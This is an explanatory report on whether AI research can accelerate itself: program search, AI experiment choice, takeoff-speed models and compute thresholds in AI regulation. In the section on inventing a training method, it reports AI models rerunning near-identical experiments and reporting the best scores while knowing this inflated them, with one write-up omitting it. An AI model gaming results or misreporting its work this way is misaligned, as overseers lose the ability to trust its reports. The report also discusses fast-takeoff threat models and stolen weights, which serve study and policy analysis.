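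Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two versions, and both have problems. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. The second version depends heavily on the assumed ratio of a third. Because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, the number of large experiments each company could run is constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation they fitted. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests a very different ratio, with about nine dollars going to everything else for each dollar spent on final runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

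The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed. If AI researchers improved it tenfold while their number also grew tenfold, research effort would grow tenfold even if researchers and experiments were strict complements.

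A single small test would have understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues trained several small models of different sizes and saw that the advantage grew with model size.

### Program search with fewer trials

Automated program search is the clearest case of AI getting good results from fewer trials. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, a language model wrote variations on a single Python function and a computer scored them. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, but it used millions of samples from the language model.

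AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, can change whole blocks of code and needs thousands of samples. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, a language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results to determine which to keep. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that 49 had been the best general result since 1969. AlphaEvolve also found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%.

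*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reduced the number of trials much further on one of AlphaEvolve's problems. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after testing fewer than 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. In *EvoAlloc* (2026), an AI decides whether to test each new program fully or discard it immediately.

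These systems use a language model to predict which changes are likely to help, rather than trying changes at random. The evolutionary search may matter less than the model, since *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods do about as well.

But counting programs leaves out the search inside them. A circle-packing program that EvoAlloc produced starts from several different arrangements and makes up to 35,000 random adjustments to each before refining the result. Some of the trial and error has therefore moved from the outer search into the programs it tests. This still saves a lot of computation, because moving circles takes very little compared with generating another program with a large language model.

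Trials cost much more when the thing being tested is itself an AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do better, though its underlying language model stays the same. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) puts the cost of one run at about $22,000. Testing one version on 60 problems cost about $350, so the budget for a run would cover only about 60 such tests. ShinkaEvolve could test more than twice as many circle-packing programs at a tiny fraction of that cost per test.

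Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, applies the same loop to training language models. An agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and kept 20 changes, which also worked in larger models. It discarded the other 97%, but with eight chips at about $2.50 an hour each, the search would have cost only around $1,200. Finding small improvements like these still requires trial and error, but it is no longer expensive.

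### Do AIs choose better experiments than people?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AIs choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, on topics such as selecting pre-training data. The human or AI described each experiment in words, and the same separate AI always ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours.

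Jaffe and Sherburn compare participants by a compute multiplier. If the best human expert on a problem needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some score and an AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and about every 14 months before that. This strongly supports the reply to Kelly, because it shows that an AI that picks better experiments can get the same result from less than half the chip time.

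The quality of the final results improved more slowly. Relative to the best expert, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AIs have learned to reach an expert's result much sooner, but this doesn't mean they can go much further than the expert.

Every problem also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The human experts never attempted this harder version, and they might have done worse on it too.

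More thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 keep thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to decide in advance what would make it stop a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, but the true effect could be zero.

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest guess is that each experiment will score the same as the last one, while random variation between identical runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed about half of the gap between the simplest guess and that limit, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030. AI research would then need much less trial and error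 on problems of this kind, although results may be harder to predict when an experiment tries something truly new.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human solutions. The test therefore measures skill at adapting and combining known methods. It also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people later wrote, and finds that AIs identify the right broad directions but are much worse at proposing the specific approaches. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, though, because an AI with better judgement would also disagree with them.

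### Can AI invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI directly tested AI's ability to invent by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a new way of training a language model after pre-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars.

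Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Over the same running time, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When they stopped making progress, both models also wasted compute by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best scores. The luckiest of ten identical runs will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, even if the method is useless. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results, but Sol's write-up didn't mention it. A human would have to check everything they reported, which reduces the advantage of having many AI researchers.

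The test can't separate research judgement from other skills, so it doesn't show that AIs lack judgement. Newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data also failed to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that part of the problem is carrying out a good idea, as well as finding one.

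The comparison is also harsh on the models, because SDPO is a published success and nobody counted the human ideas that failed before it. No human team attempted the same task with 3,000 hours of chip time, so we don't know how often one would have succeeded. A low score could mean that the models chose their experiments badly, or that inventions of this kind take more trials than anyone could run on that budget. The test covers only one invention, but it does show that thousands of dollars of experiments weren't enough for AI models of mid-2026 to match a good human idea.

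Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes one in which CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results from 45 tasks in AI research, each with up to 12 hours of chip time. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting method, and 100% means the best result possible in theory. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training. Some scores may be low because the best result in theory can be a perfect score that no method could reach. But Yi and Gosai also saw agents stop early and test the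 wrong ideas, and better judgement could fix both problems without more chips.

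## How fast would takeoff be under each answer?

Once an AI can do research as well as a person, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how many copies a company can run. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the company can then use to run it. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, estimates that these chips could run millions of copies. Ord points out that the number depends on how the model reaches that level of ability. If it needs 100 times more inference compute to do human-level work, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or 10,000 instead of a million.

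The company could also keep all million copies and run each one a hundred times more slowly. By Amodei's figures, AI works 10 to 100 times faster than people, so each copy would then work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Either way, total work per day falls by a factor of 100.

Using ten times more inference compute can also make the work up to ten times more expensive. Suppose an AI could do an hour of expert work for $1 without thinking for long. With 100 times more compute, the same work could cost $100, which is close to what many experts charge, and with 10,000 times more it could cost $10,000. At $1, the company could make large profits, buy more chips and run more copies. At $10,000, human-level AI would cost far more than hiring people, though it might still be worth using for some AI research, where one good idea can be worth millions of dollars.

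### How long would the delay last?

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose human-level work at first takes k times more computation than it would need to for mass use, and that the efficiency of running AI improves g-fold a year. After t years the remaining cost factor is k/g^t, which reaches one after

t = ln k / ln g

| Initial cost factor (k) | Hardware alone (g = 1.43) | g = 3 | g = 10 |
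|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 13 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 26 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |

A g of 3 is roughly the earlier estimate for better algorithms alone, and a g of 1.43 corresponds to hardware costs falling by 30% a year. A k much above 10,000 seems unlikely, because the gains from longer thinking often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

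AI could shorten the delay by helping with the research that makes AI cheaper. If it doubles the speed of that research from the start, every delay in the table's last two columns halves. If research speed doubles every year, removing a cost factor of 100 at g = 3 takes about 2.0 years instead of 4.2, and removing a factor of 10,000 takes 2.8 years instead of 8.4. But the high cost of running human-level AI would limit how many copies could help with this research, so most of the early speed-up would have to come from cheaper AI below human level.

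The formula also assumes that the task stays the same. If search is irreducible, better algorithms would not reduce the computation needed for new hard problems, so only the hardware column would apply to those problems.

### Capability and efficiency

Making AI more efficient is not enough for a software intelligence explosion, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026. The paper models AI research as many kinds of task, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

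If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but research has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company can give AI more kinds of tasks, but it has to divide the same chips among them. The number of AI workers then doesn't grow, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

The model expresses both requirements as returns to research effort, meaning how many times something doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion happens only if

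efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ is how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A high β means ideas quickly get harder to find, and a λ below one means researchers duplicate each other's work. The elasticity σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. The capability returns are counted in doublings of a ceiling, which is the most research the company could do at its current capability with unlimited compute.

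Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to double research effort again.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging from how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% that seems to come from better software. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above one.

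Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

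Irreducible search would slow takeoff by limiting gains in AI's efficiency at research. Suppose an AI can find a better training method, but only by trying 1,000 candidates. The task counts as automated in the model because the AI can do it. But if no algorithm can reduce the number of trials, the AI's efficiency at that task stays the same. If most AI research is like this, the efficiency returns stay below one, and there is no explosion even if AI can do almost every research task.

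The estimate of 1.07 also depends on which kind of progress continues. Tadepalli averages four measures and gives half the weight to the falling cost of running AI models. That measure alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.36. The lowest measure, which counts only the algorithmic gains since 2012 that did not depend on larger training runs, would give about 0.10. This low figure is hard to dismiss because gains that appear only in larger runs might stop if chips stayed fixed. But it measures the efficiency of training, and the takeoff model requires the efficiency of running AI.

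This model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or for training new models. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, an explosion could fail even when both conditions hold. If we roughly account for experiments by counting their compute as research effort, that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8. Other omissions point towards a faster takeoff. The model assumes AI never does every research task, and it treats superhuman judgement about what to study as merely more efficient work.

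### What other estimates of returns imply

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated returns of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could be slightly above one. Chess is especially relevant because its programs get much of their strength from search, and programmers have spent decades making that search more efficient. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, report higher returns for computer vision and language models. Forethought gives a range of one to four across several fields.

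In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision.

The last two columns of the table are this reference's own calculation. They assume that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, that chips stay fixed, and that neither experiments nor duplicated work slows progress. With returns r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

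| Estimate | Field | Returns (range) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 15% longer | 5.1 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 4% shorter | 2.1 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 11% shorter | 1.6 years |
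| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 13% shorter | 1.4 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 28% shorter | 10 months |

Takeoff can be fast whether returns are slightly above or slightly below one. A thousandfold gain takes about five years at returns of 0.83, which rule out a runaway, and two years at 1.07, which produce one. At 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the same gain would take about 900 years. Every time in the table would be four times longer if the first doubling took a year.

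How far efficiency can rise depends on physical limits as well as returns. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research with AI would compress more than three years of progress at the earlier pace into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

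These limits affect how far a runaway goes much more than how long it takes. With returns of 1.89 in the simple model above, a millionfold gain takes only about 12 days longer than a thousandfold one, because the later doublings are very short. No real laboratory could train and test new models that quickly, so experiments would slow progress long before then.

### Has the acceleration begun?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the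 plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the conclusion.

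If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If training compute doesn't grow any faster, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
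2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the amount of compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the total is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's guess. But people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. In July, METR (2026) published a lower guess, that overall research speed would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

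These calculations leave out any unusual growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since their extra ideas need testing. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

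Tripling the speed of software progress with the same compute would require labour to become about 7.4 times more productive. If compute grows in step with labour, both only have to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rebut Tadepalli's conclusion, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

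New methods can also speed up progress even when AI does little of the research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's estimate has a similar weakness because it concerns well-specified tasks.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of model ability kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

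A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can help a lot with that work without making overall progress faster than before, especially if ideas are getting harder to find. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster per year.

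Neither company held its stock of chips fixed, so neither result directly tests for a software intelligence explosion. A better test would compare progress with the growth of research compute. If progress keeps accelerating after compute growth slows, better software must be responsible. If both slow together, chips were probably the limit.

### If every hard problem needs a new search

Under irreducible search, takeoff would go only as fast as the chip supply grew. With constant spending and hardware costs falling by 30% a year, a company would need about 13 years to do 100 times as much research. Growing budgets would speed this up for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that AI companies' spending on compute has been growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, with hardware costs still falling, a hundredfold increase in computing power would take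 under three years. But five more years of such growth would raise OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 to about $35 trillion a year, more than the United States economy produces.

We should therefore expect fast progress while investors keep paying for more chips, followed by a long slowdown. Getting from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would probably take a decade or more, though a company that already had enormous data centres when it built human-level AI could do it sooner.

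An early sign would be that each new generation of models needs as much computation as the last to solve the hardest problems it can, even as old problems come to need less. Another would be that companies with more chips pull steadily ahead, however good their rivals' researchers are.

The weakest part of this view is its assumption that experience with earlier problems doesn't reduce the search needed for new ones. AlphaZero's play and Jaffe and Sherburn's results are both evidence against that. But a milder assumption is enough to predict a slow takeoff. If problems get harder as fast as AI learns to search them, each new advance will still require a lot of search, even though learning helps.

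### If results can be reused

If search results can be reused, progress would come in bursts. A company would spend months or years finding something, and then millions of copies of its AI could use it at once. Even the tenfold gain calculated earlier, for research in which 90% of the computation recurs, equals less than three years of the recent growth in research staff, and it happens only once. For the acceleration to last, each discovery would also have to reduce the search needed for later ones.

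Going from human-level AI to AI far beyond it could then take anywhere from a year or two to more than a decade, depending on how widely each result applies. One sign of wide reuse would be models improving a lot in fields where developers gave them little or no training. Faster answers to familiar questions would be much weaker evidence, since caching alone can produce them. The assumption most likely to fail is that future research will resemble past research closely enough for stored results to help. They may help less in AI research than in most fields, because researchers solve the easiest recurring problems first.

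Reuse can also make takeoff look slow and then very fast. Suppose one company spends $5 billion and three years on failed experiments before it finds a much better way to train AI. Once the method is known, a rival might need only one successful training run and could skip most of the exploration that Denain and Wu describe. The first company can also run the improved model on all its chips as soon as training ends.

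An outside observer would see little progress for three years, then one company suddenly far ahead and several others catching up within months. Even if rivals could copy a discovery with little compute, finding the next one would still take a lot. Epoch AI lists three ways companies with less compute can keep up, which are finding better algorithms faster than their rivals, replicating rivals' innovations, and training on the outputs of rivals' models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders. Copying can still speed up frontier progress indirectly, because more companies start their next search from the same advanced point.

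Copiers would also fall further behind during a fast takeoff, even if they copied each discovery as quickly as they do today. Open models are now about three or four months behind the leaders. If AI progressed ten times faster, a three-month delay would leave copiers as far behind as a delay of two and a half years would today, and they could lose any real chance of competing.

### If most search is waste

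Takeoff would be fastest if most of the compute used for search is removable waste, because a company could improve its AI without waiting for more chips. In the table above, returns of 1.2 to 1.9 make AI a thousand times more efficient in about 10 to 19 months. Takeoff could be faster still if Byrnes is right that a much simpler learning algorithm exists, because most of the gain could come within weeks of finding it. But finding that algorithm might take many years, so we can't predict when takeoff will start from the amount of removable waste.

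The gains would end when no waste was left to remove. If this happened soon after AI reached human level, takeoff could be very fast for the first year and much slower after that.

The clearest warning of a fast takeoff would be efficiency gains that keep accelerating while research compute stays flat. Large gains in small training runs would also matter, because most of the measured algorithmic progress of the past decade appeared only in large runs. A model that matched the leading models after training on a few hundred chips would be much stronger evidence than a fall in prices, which can come from competition or cheaper hardware.

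This view depends most on being able to find the waste with little compute. Engineers can often see that a chip is idle or that a model writes too much, but they usually can't tell that a whole approach is wasteful until someone finds a better one. If the next better approach, like the transformer, shows most of its advantage only in large experiments, an AI would have to wait for more chips before it could remove much of its waste, even if it had a lot to remove.

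## What would each answer mean for governing AI through computing power?

Computing power gives governments a convenient way to pick out the few advanced AI models that deserve oversight. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Computing power also depends on advanced chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

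Training compute has also been a fair guide to ability. Ord notes that models improved fairly predictably with more computation, so regulators could set a training-compute threshold that covered only the few strongest models. Such a threshold works less well if developers can move computation from training to run time, copy the results of another developer's search, or find a method that needs much less computation.

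### The rules in force

A training-compute threshold is a legal or treaty limit that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that could significantly affect the EU market. The European Commission can designate other models (guidelines reprinted by PPC Land, 2025). Developers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). They have two weeks to notify the Commission once they reach the threshold or expect to (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Since August 2026 the Commission has had full enforcement powers. These include model evaluations and fines of up to 3% of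 worldwide turnover or €15 million (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (text from Counsel Stack, a legal database). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California is now putting its law into practice, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Both Europe and California allow models above their thresholds but give the developers extra duties.

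Export controls apply to chips instead of models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the details several times. Some chips probably still reach China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

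### What Congress is considering

Three bills pending in the US Congress would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed triggers. Its July 2026 version, described in *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), applied to any developer that had trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It put the heaviest duties on the richest companies. A "large" developer had revenues above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while a "very large" one had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden parts of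 them.

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act differ mainly in what triggers them. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to frontier models without giving a compute figure.

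### A treaty with much lower limits

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty under which countries would stop trying to build superintelligence until they knew how to build it safely. The table below lists the treaty's three thresholds, as described by Ruiloba Portilla, with those in national laws and bills. The last column assumes chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second that achieve 40% of that speed.

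| Threshold (FLOP) | Where | What happens above it | Chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's proposed treaty | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight | 10 |
| 10^23 | MIRI's proposed treaty | Ban on post-training, such as reinforcement learning | 100 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed treaty | Ban on training | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | 10,000 |
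| 10^26 | SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act | Transparency and reporting duties | 100,000 |

Google's PaLM, trained in 2022, used about 2.5 times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The limits are this low because a ban has to stop dangerous models from being built, whereas the existing laws only have to identify their developers. But ten chips fit in a cupboard, so enforcing the lowest threshold would be far harder than monitoring the world's largest data centres.

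### If every hard problem needs a new search

If search is irreducible, an AI's power depends on both its trained model and whether its user has enough chips to search for the answer to each hard problem.

Higher inference costs make stolen weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) less valuable. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and $100 million running it. A thief who copies the weights and runs the model as much as the company does avoids 91% of the total cost. If the model needs 100 times more inference compute, as in a scenario that Ord considers, running it costs $10 billion and the thief avoids only 9%. Open-weight models become less useful, and less worrying, for the same reason.

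The exception is someone who wants only a few very good answers, such as a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon. Ord points out that if extra inference compute can make up for weaker training, more models become dangerous when such people use them. A question that normally costs one cent to answer would cost $100 with 10,000 times more computation, which is too much for most customers but very little for a terrorist group.

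How much control governments gain through chips depends on the same difference in scale. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Running a million copies at 100 tokens a second each would occupy about 50,000 chips at 40% of their rated speed, or 200,000 at a more pessimistic 10%. A country without that many chips couldn't run a huge workforce of AI researchers, and if search is irreducible, it couldn't make up for the shortage with better algorithms. But 10,000 attempts at a single problem, each 10 million tokens long, would occupy only 20 to 80 chips for a month, which is too few for export controls to reliably keep from anyone.

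Ord is more pessimistic about chip controls than this example suggests. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can be spread over many smaller data centres and companies. Ord therefore expects export controls, data-centre monitoring and rules that make cloud companies check their customers to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. The million-copy workforce could also be spread out, so governments would have to track the total supply of chips as well as the largest data centres. Few current laws require anything of companies that rent out chips. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and New York's law cover only model developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have covered compute providers.

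Irreducible search could also give governments some warning. Ord suggests that if the first human-level AI costs more than human workers, policymakers could see it demonstrated and safety researchers could study it before it changed the economy. If the cost fell only because hardware got cheaper, a system that started out 100 times too expensive would stay too expensive for about 13 years.

### Can thinking at run time defeat a threshold?

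Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. Its training compute is one-hundredth of California's threshold, but it performs like a model trained with ten times the threshold. The example fits the exchange rate that Ord cites, in which ten times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference compute is worth between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training, and the example needs 1,000 times more.

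Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the data weaken this worry, because performance levelled off in every period studied and models with more training did better at every token budget. If that continues, a model's training compute limits how much extra inference compute can improve it, and training-compute thresholds remain useful. Ord had also acknowledged that performance might plateau, but noted that companies keep finding ways to use more inference compute before it does. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

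Ruiloba Portilla measured single benchmark runs and left repeated sampling and filtering for future work. That omits the run-time computation that matters most here, since generating many answers and keeping the best is the simplest form of search. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores on all five of their benchmarks. The plateaus are therefore good evidence about one long attempt, but weaker evidence about thousands of attempts when the results can be checked reliably.

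A regulator can account for models that think longer at run time by lowering the training-compute threshold. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. If that is right, and extra inference compute keeps helping for two to three orders of magnitude, thinking longer can make up for about 27 to 140 times less training compute. The threshold would then have to be between about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to catch every model that could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

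Ord mentions a more selective version that would keep the 10^26 threshold for ordinary models and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This would spare many harmless models, but Ord warns that it would make the rule less clear, and clarity is the rule's main advantage. Nearly every new model can now reason at length, so the lower threshold would probably apply to most of them anyway.

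### If results can be reused

If search is reusable, the first developer to reach a dangerous ability still needs a lot of computation, so a threshold should catch that developer, but copies are harder to catch. Generating DeepSeek's reasoning examples and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them took a few times 10^21 FLOP, not counting the student's pre-training. That is well under a thousandth of the EU threshold.

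The EU's guidance deals with part of this problem. PPC Land explains that developers must count all the computation that contributes to a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples written by an AI). For distilled models, they must also count the computation that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A smaller version of a general-purpose model therefore still counts as general-purpose. The 10^25 threshold is also based on cumulative compute, so the same counting method should apply.

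Counting the computation used to train the teacher model matters much more than counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is small by comparison. This is easy when a company distils its own model. A rival that trains on answers bought through an ordinary customer account doesn't know how much computation the teacher took, and if it lacked permission, it has good reason to hide what it did. SB 53 is less strict about distillation because its definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but not the training of a separate teacher.

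Open-weight models match the leading models after about three or four months, so rules that cover only the first developer might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only that long. Governments could use the time to fix vulnerable software or restrict sales of dangerous materials. Protecting weights is also most valuable under this answer, because a thief who steals them gets the results of a search they would otherwise have to repeat.

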